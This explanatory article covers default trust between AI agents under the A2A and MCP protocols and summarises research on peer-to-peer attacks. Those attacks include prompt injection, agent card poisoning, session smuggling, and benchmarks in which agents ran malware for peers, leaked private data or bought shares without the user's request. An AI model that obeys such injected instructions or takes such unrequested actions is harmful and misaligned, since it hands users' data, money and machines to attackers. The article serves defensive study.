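# Default trust between AI agents and how it is exploited across conversations and sessions

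## What is default trust between AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or buying a ticket, as well as write text. Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, or peers. A travel-planning agent, for example, might ask a hotel chain's agent to search for rooms, then build an itinerary from the reply. An agent shows default trust when it accepts a peer's claim, shares private information with the peer or carries out its request without checking that particular claim, disclosure or request. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, write that developers often design agents to trust their collaborators in this way.

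A peer may log in with valid credentials at the start of a conversation, and the agent may still take its tenth message on default trust, because the login is not specific to that message and has no bearing on whether it is true. Default trust is not necessarily a mistake. An agent that relies on an honest peer finishes its work sooner, but it would have treated a dishonest peer the same way.

### How an agent works

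A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. An agent's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the agent's job and its limits. Software around the model adds the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. When the model calls a tool, the software runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces an answer. All the text the model can use at one time must fit in its context window.

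A model's context window holds the developer's rules, the user's wishes, a page from a stranger's website and a message from a peer, all as the same kind of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to heed them, but the labels are also text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warns that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this to the old telephone network, where commands to the switch travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could issue a command by whistling. Telephone engineers solved the problem in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel, but language models still receive instructions and data through the same one.

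Prompt injection exploits this with text that an agent reads as material for its task but that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The software may carry out the line as a command instead of just reading it. Databases have a similar problem, in which an attacker's input can run as a command, but programmers have reliable remedies for it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

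### Turns, sessions and memory

How much one agent can know about another depends on what it keeps from their interactions. A turn is a single message from one side, and an agent that receives only one turn has little more than the contents of that message to judge by. A session is a continuous exchange in which earlier messages remain available to the participants, so an agent can compare the ninth turn with the second and notice that a price has changed. The peer can also use everything the agent has revealed earlier in the session to shape its next message.

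State is the wider term for whatever a program retains from one step to the next, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished booking, or the stage a task has reached. Some of it disappears when the session ends. Persistent memory is information an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. It is usually kept in a file or database, and the software copies entries from there back into the context window. A travel agent with persistent memory could recall that a hotel's agent quoted a false price last month, if that fact was stored and the travel agent can recognise the same peer again. A peer's false statements can also persist in memory, and the attack known as memory poisoning exploits this. Each agent keeps its own records, so one may still have all of a conversation that the other no longer has.

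### A2A, MCP and the trust boundary

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents that different parties build and run. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. More than 150 organizations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project. In A2A's terms, a client agent delegates a task to a remote agent elsewhere on the network.

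A client agent first fetches the remote agent's agent card, a file, normally at a fixed web address, that describes the remote agent's identity and skills and how to connect to it. The client agent then sends a message. The remote agent either answers immediately or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier that moves through named states such as working, completed or failed. In the input-required state, the remote agent needs more information, such as a travel date, before it can continue, and the client agent sends it in another message. It is therefore normal under A2A for the remote agent to ask the client agent questions about the work it was assigned. Session smuggling, in which a remote agent inserts extra requests between a legitimate request and its answer, depends on such exchanges.

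A context identifier links the messages and tasks of one conversation. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents should treat everything that shares an identifier as one session, and they may keep history and internal state under it for as long as their own policies allow. In MuleSoft's implementation, a caller that reuses an identifier brings the earlier conversation into each new task. Ghumare explains that A2A assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the client agent sees a card, a task and its states, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The card might look the same even after an operator replaced the model or an intruder altered the memory.

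The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects models to tools and data. Its maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits. MCP has three parts. The host is the application that contains the model and the conversation. Inside it, a client handles the connection to each server, and the server offers tools, such as a flight search. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), follows a trip-planning request through these parts. The model works out what the user wants and writes a structured request, the client turns it into a protocol message, the server picks the matching tool, and the result returns the same way. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. A single system often uses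 both, since a remote agent needs its own tools.

The two protocols handle sessions differently, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. MCP connections used to have protocol-level sessions. The specification of July 28, 2026 removed them and made MCP stateless, so every request carries all the information a server needs to process it. Servers can still keep state between calls. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives the example of a shopping basket, where the server issues an identifier for the basket and the model passes it back with each later call. The full conversation, however, stays with the host, and under MCP's design principles a server should not be able to read it. Unit 42, writing before the new specification, considered MCP servers ill suited to attacks that develop over many turns, because they generally kept no session history and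 typically ran no AI model. The basket example weakens the first reason, and the protocol doesn't guarantee the second, since whoever operates a server decides whether it runs a model.

A trust boundary separates components run by one responsible party from those run by others. Agents under one company's administrator are all on the same side of it, and Unit 42 judges the risk of session smuggling to be lower in such a system. A2A is largely meant for communication across the boundary, as when the user's organization runs the client agent and a hotel runs the remote one. In MCP, the boundary lies between host and server whenever an outside party runs the server. An operator can use the boundary to identify who is responsible for a component, but components on the operator's own side may still be unsafe, since an agent in another department may have read a hostile web page.

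### Belief, disclosure and action

An agent can trust a peer by default in three ways, by believing its claims, disclosing information to it, or acting on its requests. The NSA defines implicit trust as one agent assuming, without explicit verification, that another's output is valid. This definition covers only the first way, believing a peer's claims.

The other two forms need separate treatment because they can go wrong even when the agent's beliefs are correct. A booking agent can ask for a guest's passport number without saying anything false, and the travel agent that sends it may not have been misled about any fact, but it has still given a stranger information it should have kept private. Disclosure is also the hardest of the three to undo. An agent can correct a false belief when better evidence arrives, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but an agent can't take back information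 that a peer has received. Each form can also increase the risk from the others. For example, an agent that lists its tools for a peer makes it easier for that peer to word a request that those tools can carry out.

### Who sent it, what supports it, and is it permitted?

Boots (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that a peer's message raises questions of identity, evidence and permission, and that answering one does not answer the others. Authentication establishes who sent a message. Evidence, including provenance (a record of where information came from and how it was changed), bears on whether the message is true. Authorization establishes whether an action is permitted. In Boots's example, an organization asks its agent to draft an event brief. A peer service that has agreed to check the facts declares the brief verified and asks for it to be published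 immediately. Even if the peer is the service it claims to be, the organization has approved only a draft.

The same division applies to the hotel. Suppose a user asks a travel agent to reserve two nights in Lisbon without paying anything in advance. A hotel's booking agent replies that the hotel has a room at 140 euros a night, that every other hotel in the district is full, and that the travel agent should pay for the whole stay now with the user's stored card.

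The valid signature and authenticated connection show that the hotel sent the message. The hotel's statement about its own price is about the best evidence available, since the hotel sets that price. But it has no special authority on whether its competitors are full, which a search would quickly show. The user ruled out paying in advance, so the payment would be unauthorized even if the message were authentic and entirely true.

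In the opposite case, an unknown price-comparison agent might send the travel agent a link to the hotel's own booking page, which lists the room at 140 euros with nothing due until arrival. The sender's identity is in doubt, but once the travel agent has confirmed that the page belongs to the hotel, the evidence is good, and a reservation on those terms is what the user asked for.

The protocols help most with identity. A2A lets an operator sign an agent card so that a client agent can detect tampering, but Ghumare (2026, part 2) stresses that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the signature. Ghumare also advises treating the card as untrusted input, because its descriptions enter the client agent's context window. MCP leaves more to its implementers. In May 2026, before the new specification tightened some authorization rules, the NSA observed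 that many implementations omitted authentication entirely.

The A2A specification requires a remote agent to check every request against the caller's access rights, and lets each agent define those rights. This protects the hotel's records from other people's travel agents, but only software on the Lisbon user's own side can enforce the user's condition about payment. A2A also has a state in which a remote agent signals that it needs authorization before continuing. Ghumare notes that entering this state does not by itself authorize anything.

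### The confused deputy, and a peer that answers back

If the travel agent pays anyway, it becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Boots traces the idea to Hardy (1988). Here, the travel agent charges the user's card, which the booking agent cannot charge itself. The payment would look normal afterwards because an authorized agent made it. The NSA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and others released guidance on agents that April, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn that logs of such an action may appear legitimate and so delay detection.

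Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy. The NCSC recommends thinking of it that way, calls language models "inherently confusable", and says the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not carry over to them. A peer can also confuse a deputy by openly making a request and giving a misleading reason, such as that the user has already agreed. Boots classifies a false report of approval, combined with an instruction to proceed, as both prompt injection and social engineering, which is an attack that deceives the recipient about a person, a role or an obligation.

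Unlike a poisoned document, a hostile peer can adjust its attack during a conversation. Whoever plants a document has to guess in advance which agent will read it, what tools that agent has and what wording will work, and then gets one attempt per reading. Unit 42 points out that a hostile agent can hold a conversation, adapt its approach and build up false trust over several interactions. In the Lisbon case, a booking agent that was refused could ask why, learn of the user's condition, and return with a request for a "refundable deposit". The travel agent would have little reason to find the question odd, because it started the conversation and still needs a room, and the user would probably see only the final answer. Tests with fixed documents may therefore understate a peer's success rate. A filter that stops nine in ten fixed texts may do much worse against a sender that can see which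 nine failed.

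## Do agents obey a peer where they would refuse a person?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models, in versions dated November 2024 to July 2025, would run the same harmful command when it reached them by different routes. Seventeen ran it when it came in a user's prompt, 15 when it came in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The researchers conclude that models apply different security rules to agents than to people. Their results show that agents often run malware for a peer. They are weaker evidence that the agents complied because a peer was asking, since the wording of the message and the agent's job also changed from route to route.

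### One command by three routes

The agents that ran the command had a tool for typing into a Linux terminal. The command unpacked a hidden program and started it in the background, and the program connected to a second machine representing the attacker's. Lupinacci and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when that connection arrived, so each success was a working takeover of the computer, not just a reply agreeing to help.

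In the direct route, the user's prompt contained the command. In the document route, the researchers hid the command as tiny white text on a white page, in a collection that the agent searched to answer questions (retrieval-augmented generation). A well-meaning user then asked about the document's subject. The peer route used two agents. The calling agent dealt with the user and read the poisoned document but had no terminal, so it passed the command to an invoked agent that had one. This tested whether the invoked agent would stop a command that came from an ordinary agent misled by a document.

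The researchers combined three versions of the command with two wrapper messages to make six prompts. In one message, they replaced letters with digits to get past filters and demanded that the model run the command immediately, without confirmation. In the other, they told the model to ignore what it knew about a topic and not to answer until it had run the command. They tested each model on each prompt up to three times per route. Every run was a new conversation, so rapport from earlier conversations can't explain the results.

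Meta's Llama 4 was the only model that refused every direct prompt from a user but ran the command for a peer agent. It also refused the command in every document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused it in every document too, but ran it for both users and peers. Users would seldom have noticed a successful attack through a document or a peer, because the system usually still answered their question correctly.

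### What a rate of 100% means

Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable on a route if a single trial succeeded. With six prompts and up to three runs of each, a model faced up to 18 trials on that route. If trials were independent, a model that resisted 19 attempts in 20 would still have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.95^18) of being called vulnerable after 18 trials. At a success rate of about 17% per trial, there would be an even chance that all 18 models would be called vulnerable. Repeated runs of one prompt are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lower these figures somewhat.

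Counting this way makes sense for an operator whose attacker can keep trying, since one success is enough to lose control of the machine. But it is a poor way to compare routes, because the rates are all near the top of the scale. The peer route succeeded on one more model than the direct route and three more than the document route. If the route made no difference, three disagreements between two routes would still all favor the same route one time in four.

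An earlier version of the paper shows how much the method matters. It tested 17 models and found 41.2% vulnerable through the direct route, 52.9% through documents and 82.4% through peers, while one model resisted all three. That version used only one form of the command, and its direct test asked the agent to check a document's text for anything malicious and run the command if it seemed safe. The totals imply that, of the 16 models in both versions, at least eight went from resistant to vulnerable on the direct route and at least two on the peer route. The gap between the direct and peer routes shrank from 41 percentage points to under six.

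The prompt-by-prompt results in the later version are more informative than either set of headline rates. For seven of the models, the table shows how many of the six prompts led to at least one takeover. It also shows the approximate share across all 18.

| Model | User's prompt | Document | Peer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
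| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All 18 models | nearly 75% | nearly 60% | just over 80% |

The two Claude models count as vulnerable on all three routes in the headline results, but together they complied with three of 12 direct prompts, two of 12 documents and nine of 12 requests from a peer. The most cautious models showed the largest increase in compliance when a peer made the request, while several permissive ones complied no more often with a peer than with a user. This pattern is the study's strongest evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but the headline rates don't show it.

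The share for the peer route overstates how often a single run succeeds, because a prompt counted as a success if any of its three runs worked. If every prompt were equally effective and every run independent, just over 80% across three runs would correspond to a little over 40% in a single run, which is still far too high for an agent with a terminal.

These figures cannot be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of the models in the study, from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them available to developers at the time.

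### What else changed between the routes

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that mutual trust was the only relevant difference between the routes, because each agent had the same internal structure on all of them. But the message the invoked agent received also differed. On the direct and document routes, the model received the command inside one of the two manipulative messages, whereas on the peer route the calling agent removed that wording and sent only the command.

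The researchers take this as a sign of how little effort the peer route needs, since nobody had to deceive the invoked agent. But the missing wording could also have made the attack easier. A message that spells words with digits and forbids questions looks like an attack, and a model may refuse it more because of the wording than the command inside. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all three commands when a user sent them in the digit-spelled message and ran all three when the user sent them in the other message, so wording alone was enough to change its response. No user in the study asked in plain words for the command to be run, so the results don't show whether a person making the peer's exact request would have been any less successful.

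The invoked agent also had a different job. All three system prompts included an instruction to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", but the invoked agent's prompt also read, "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." On the other two routes, the prompt described a technical assistant that might receive explanations, documents or commands. The agent in the document route also had a question to answer, so the command interrupted its task, while the invoked agent only had to run what it received. Llama 4's behaviour might therefore reflect trust in a peer, obedience to its role, or both.

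A smaller test suggests that trust in peers is not the complete explanation. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only run ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack added the harmful command after the network address that the tool expected. All three models passed the whole string to the tool when it came from a user or a document, and the attack succeeded. It failed only when a peer sent the string, because all three then extracted just the address. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this failure to the absence of manipulative wording, which would mean that the wording mattered more than the sender.

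The attack worked again on the peer route when the tool gave access to a file-search program with an option for running other commands. A narrow tool is safer only if nobody can use its options to do something broader. The ping result also should not reassure operators much, because the same three models failed on the other two routes.

A cleaner experiment would keep the command's wording and the model's role and tools the same, and change only the stated sender. It would also include harmless commands, since a model that refuses everything from peers would otherwise look safe.

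### How developers want models to treat other agents

Knowing what its developers intended helps in judging the invoked agent's behaviour. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out how the company wants them to behave. Claude should give weight to the instructions of its "principals" and act on their behalf. These principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Another agent can be a non-principal, such as one that negotiates for the other side in a deal. Claude should be courteous to non-principal agents that are courteous in return, but it is "not required to follow" their instructions and can treat them with suspicion "if it becomes clear they are being adversarial".

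An agent that delegates work has a higher standing than its subagents. Anthropic assigns the roles of operator and user by a party's position in the conversation, regardless of what kind of entity it is. When one instance of Claude directs others as its subagents, it "is acting as an operator and/or user" for each of them. What the subagents send back counts as a conversational input, as do search results and shared documents. Claude should treat any instructions in these inputs as information and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

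The invoked agent in the malware experiment was in much the same position as one of these subagents. A Claude model applying the rule there should accept tasks from the calling agent but refuse to run the malware. Anthropic tells Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be, and compares Claude to an employee who follows reasonable orders but not ones that would cause serious harm. On this reading, the mistake was failing to judge the command, and an agent could make that mistake without trusting its peer more than it should.

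The rule gives a different result for the travel agent in Lisbon, because it is the one delegating to the hotel's booking agent. The booking agent's demand to pay for the whole stay is a conversational input, so the travel agent should take note of it but follow the user's instruction not to pay in advance. The constitution has no similarly explicit rule for the booking agent, which receives a request from a stranger's agent. Anthropic writes that it also wants Claude to use discernment when roles are ambiguous, and that it will probably provide more detailed guidance on systems with several models.

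OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls OpenAI's version the Chain of Command. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed "root" rules highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool messages, the assistant's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text. A model should ignore instructions at this level unless a higher level delegates authority to them.

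The list has no separate level for other agents, so a peer's authority depends on how the developer's software labels its message. A reply delivered as a tool result has no authority of its own, but the same text delivered as a user message has a user's authority. OpenAI allows the second use because its user role carries end users' messages and is also a "catch-all" for other data the model should receive. The model can't change the label, so the same peer can have very different authority in two applications that use the same model.

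Attackers can also exploit delegated authority. A user who asks an agent to follow an installation guide wants it to act on the guide's instructions, even though they arrive through a tool. In its October 2025 update, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes give relevant tool outputs implicit authority, if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI mentions no further change to the authority levels in the updates it lists for December 2025 and August 2026.

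In the Model Spec's example of where this should stop, a user tells the assistant to follow security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The assistant should ask the user to confirm before changing anything. A hostile peer could similarly add a damaging step to work that the user did ask for. The model then has to notice that one step doesn't fit, which is harder than ignoring every instruction from a tool.

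OpenAI also requires an agent that delegates to ensure that subagents and third parties work within the scope the user agreed to, including limits on cost and any later order to stop. A company can enforce this among its own agents. When an agent delegates across a trust boundary, it can state the limits, but under A2A it can't see inside the remote agent to check that it follows them.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as intended. Askell and Carlsmith write in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI makes a similar admission about its production models. OpenAI has also built a set of 596 short test conversations, some with tool messages, to check whether models follow particular clauses of the Model Spec. Such tests, like the malware experiment, matter more to an operator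 than the rules because they record what models do, while the rules describe only intended behaviour.

### False authority and dishonest colleagues

A peer may also claim authority it doesn't have, or work with another dishonest agent to mislead the rest of a group. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for attacks on teams of agents. It has 50 test cases for each of six kinds of attack, and covers news, education, finance, healthcare and law, with a team of four agents in each field. The researchers tested ten models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and several small open models. They used AutoGen, a software framework for agents, to organise the teams in three ways, with a central orchestrator assigning the work, with a fixed order of turns, or with each agent choosing who goes next. They also ran some of the models in a second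 framework, CrewAI.

In the impersonation attack, the researchers added a phrase to the user's request saying that an administrator or other authority had asked for it. Averaged over the ten models, the attack succeeded in 78% of cases with an orchestrator, 80% with fixed turns and 82% when agents chose the next speaker. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute this to agents prioritizing perceived authority. However, the phrase may have had little effect, because malicious instructions added to the user's request without any such claim succeeded in 82%, 79% and 68% of cases in the same three arrangements. The comparison is rough because the attacks used different tasks, but it shows no clear gain from invoking an authority in the first two arrangements.

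The false claim also came through the user's prompt, so the test doesn't measure how agents respond when a peer makes one. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should be wary of giving more than a user's level of trust to unverified text in the user's part of the conversation that claims to come from the operator. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for safer behaviour, because it would accept that request from a user anyway. The same approach would suit peers. An agent needs little proof before obeying a peer that tells it to stop, but much more before obeying one that tells it to delete records.

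Attacks by dishonest agents inside the team had mixed results. To test collusion, the researchers rewrote some agents' system prompts so that they would cooperate towards a harmful goal. This succeeded in about 4% of cases with an orchestrator, 13% with fixed turns and 3% when agents chose the next speaker. Agents told to contradict one another and derail the task succeeded in 10%, 23% and 14% of cases in the same three setups. A single agent that produced wrong or nonsensical output (a Byzantine agent) succeeded in 44% to 47% of cases.

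Almost none of the failed attacks ended in a refusal. The researchers scored nearly all of them as failed attempts to complete the harmful task, so the low figures for collusion don't show that the honest agents were suspicious. In several collusion cases, one dishonest agent finished its part and the other didn't, which counted as a failure overall. The scores depend both on whether the altered agents carried out their instructions and on whether the honest agents went along with the altered ones, so a more capable pair of colluding agents might succeed more often against the same colleagues.

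### Why an agent might comply

The simplest explanation for the malware results is the role an agent is given. Developers divide work among agents so that each can do its part without repeating the others' checks, and a prompt that describes an agent as the one that carries out operations encourages it to leave judgement to whoever calls it. If this is the main cause, a different role prompt should reduce compliance even when the model stays the same. Lupinacci and colleagues kept their prompts minimal to test whether the models were secure without extra instructions, so their rates don't show what effect specific rules about peers would have.

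The TAMAS results suggest that the software around a model can greatly affect its safety, at least for some models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had safety scores between 14 and 32 out of 100 in the AutoGen framework but 77 and 91 in the two CrewAI arrangements, largely because it refused more often. Kavathekar and colleagues report that CrewAI was safer overall and credit its practice of assigning tasks to agents at the start. But the difference is modest without Llama 3.1 8B. The other six models averaged 30 and 27 in CrewAI, and 31, 21 and 28 in AutoGen.

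Lupinacci and colleagues put much of the blame on what they call "capability implies permission", meaning that a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. Five of their models recognised a direct prompt as malicious and ran the command anyway. Kavathekar and colleagues similarly saw an agent flag a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then delete them. Better detection alone wouldn't help in such cases, because the agent already has evidence of danger and doesn't act on it. But this cause applies however a request arrives, so it can explain why an agent with a terminal runs a harmful command, but not why Llama 4 ran one for a peer after refusing a user who offered it the same terminal.

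Training to be helpful could have a similar effect. Developers want models to finish tasks without constant questions. OpenAI considers it impractical to ask for confirmation at every step, and Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. Claude may follow an operator's instruction without hearing the reason for it, as a new employee would. An agent trained this way could be more willing to obey a peer if it sees the peer as a colleague with a legitimate task and a strangely worded prompt as an attack. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest a related cause. They propose that models learned to be careful with users and not with other agents because safety training has mostly dealt with conversations between people and models. Their ping test fits this idea poorly, because the models were more careful with a peer's message than with a user's.

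Some of the compliance could come from where a peer's message appears in the model's input, without any special attitude to agents. When one agent calls another, the software may put the caller's message where a user's request would normally go, and the model has learned to carry out text in that position. In the malware experiment, the calling agent received the hidden text as part of a document to read, then turned it into a task for the next agent. The command was then treated as a request, although no person with authority had approved it. An operator can prevent this by attaching a record of the command's source to the request, so that the software controlling the terminal can apply the rules for text from a document.

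## How can a peer steer an agent within one conversation?

A remote agent can influence a client agent before they exchange any messages, because the client reads the remote agent's card when deciding whether to use that agent. Once the remote agent has a task, it can also influence the client through the questions A2A lets it ask. A hostile agent can do both without breaking the protocol's rules.

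### Instructions in an agent card

The client agent's software copies the plain-language parts of each agent card, such as the description and skills, into the model's context window so the model can choose an agent for the task. The card's publisher controls that text, and so does anyone who breaks into the website that hosts it.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* traces an attack of this kind through a simulated hotel booking. Before any user made a request, the client agent downloaded and stored the cards of all the remote agents it knew, including one with hostile instructions in its description. A user then requested a room and supplied a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. To plan the booking, the client's software gave the model the request, every stored agent card and a list of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. The model sent all the booking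 information, including the payment details, to an address specified in the poisoned card. It then delegated the booking to the hotel agent, as the user expected.

Because the model read all the cards together, the same attack could work even if the client agent chose a different agent for the job. Keysight gives no success rate, and it presents the attack partly to promote a testing product that now includes the attack.

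Cohen, in *One Agent to Rule Them All*, also finds that text from an outsider's card ends up in the delegating agent's instructions. Cohen reports using this weakness for data theft, phishing, denial of service and spread to other parts of the system, while the system appeared to the user to behave normally. The attacker still has to get the hostile agent installed. Cohen does this by exploiting users' trust in language models and the models' tendency to make things up, so that the user's own assistant leads the user to install it.

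An agent's card can also divert work to it just by exaggerating its abilities. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up four dummy agents. One converted currencies, and another was described as doing everything well and as the agent that should always get the task. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the model's reasoning identified the currency agent as the most appropriate, but the model then picked the one with the exaggerated description. The consultant tried only one question on one model, but the description took no technical skill to write.

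A2A has no way to check such claims. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 1.0 of the specification for attacks that remain possible when every party obeys it and turns on every optional protection. It finds that an agent, even one with a signed card, can advertise a skill it lacks, receive confidential material for the task and return invented results without causing a protocol error. MCP has a similar weakness in its tool descriptions. A client adds these to the model's context after connecting to a server, so a hostile server can influence the model before anyone uses its tools, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out.

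Few public cards seem to contain attacks so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing text included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation. The annotators judged only the text, so a card they called benign could still belong to a hostile agent.

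The same researchers tested whether a separate model, with no tools or memory, could screen cards before the client agent reads them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and about 14 of the benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the benign cards. Nine models detected between 26% and 92% of 260 hostile cards that the researchers generated, so an operator who relies on screening needs to test the specific model they use. Even a perfect screen would not affect what a remote agent does after the client agent has chosen it.

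### Questions before the answer

Unit 42 described session smuggling in October 2025 and demonstrated it twice, using Google's Agent Development Kit and A2A, according to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*. In both demonstrations, the client agent was a financial assistant and the hostile remote agent was a research assistant.

In the first demonstration, a user asked the financial assistant for an investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which replied with what looked like a clarifying question. The financial assistant answered, and the research assistant asked another. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the original request and the final result, alternating between calls to the research assistant and its responses, or roughly eight rounds. During these rounds,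 the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its list of tools, the format for calling each tool and the entire chat history. The research assistant then supplied the briefing.

In the second demonstration, the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an attack like the first. The user again asked for news. This time the research assistant replied with extra "processing requirements", and the financial assistant took four actions the user had not requested, resulting in the purchase of ten shares. The news summary then arrived as usual.

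The research assistant's messages reached the financial assistant as responses to a function call. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, a model should treat instructions in such responses as information, so the financial assistant should not have bought the shares. These rules help less with the first demonstration, because a client agent often has to answer questions to complete its task, and one that answers too fully has not clearly followed an instruction.

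The financial assistant acted as a confused deputy when it bought the shares. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* cites comparable work by Kim and colleagues, in which an external agent triggered sensitive operations through an internal MCP tool without violating the protocol or escalating privileges.

### Why a conversation helps the attacker

Unit 42 attributes the attack's strength to four properties, one of which is retained state. Retained state lets the research assistant build on earlier answers, and it also leaves more information in the client agent to extract. The financial assistant's context window still held the portfolio from the user's previous request, so the research assistant could ask about it even though it had nothing to do with the news.

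Over several turns, an attacker can split one alarming request into small ones that each look like a clarification. Lotfi and colleagues note that a remote agent under A2A can pause a task to ask for input, resume it and pause again without limit. Unit 42 cites earlier research in which attacks over many turns were harder to defend against, but the number of tries may matter more than gradual persuasion. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Yang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of many turns, for direct requests, to repeated attempts and the feedback from each refusal. This would still favor a hostile remote agent, which has to wait for a client agent to start a session but can then keep trying for as long as the client agent answers.

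Adaptation makes those attempts more useful, since the research assistant can fit its next request to the tools it has just learned about.

Finally, the user normally sees only the finished answer. Unit 42's screenshots show the smuggled messages because they come from a developer interface that displays every internal step, but an ordinary chat window would probably hide them. The user received the news briefing, so nothing in the result suggested a problem.

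### How often does it work?

Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is. It reported no success rates, did not compare a range of models, and had not observed the attack in the wild at the time of publication. Two later studies measured similar attacks, but neither reproduced session smuggling under A2A.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested an assistant that planned travel, a home purchase or insurance with an outside service agent that was secretly hostile. The assistant could consult the user's synthetic emails, calendar and financial records. In 611 attacks, the service agent tried to extract a private detail by giving a plausible reason for needing it. In another 253, it tried to make the assistant misuse a tool or choose something against the user's wishes, such as an expensive extra. The attacks usually came in the second or third turn, after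 the agents had made some progress on the task. The table gives the results for travel. Its last column shows the share of the plan completed during the privacy attacks.

| Model | Private detail disclosed | Harmful action or choice | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
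| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Every model disclosed information more often than it took a harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap, so a model that resists a demand like the one for ten shares may still answer the questions that came before it. The two models with the lowest disclosure rates also left more of the plan unfinished than most, which suggests that they disclosed less partly because they did less. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The rates cover whole conversations, so they do not isolate the effect of having several turns.

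Farajidizaji and colleagues tested five newer or still widely known open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model played an agent that had access to a confidential record and took part in a workplace group chat. Its instructions allowed it to discuss the work but not to post any of five protected details, such as a patient's name. The attacker, an agent running on GLM 5.2, posed as a colleague and adapted its requests to the replies. It could not invent emergencies or claim authority beyond its role.

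The choice of model affected disclosure far more than the number of attackers did. Each model had 168 conversations with a single attacker. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning disclosed at least one protected detail in 99.4% of them, Qwen3-8B in 98.8%, and GPT-OSS 120B in 58.9%. GLM 5.2 did so in one conversation, and Muse Glimmer 30B in none. Four coordinated attackers with the same total budget of text did no better than one.

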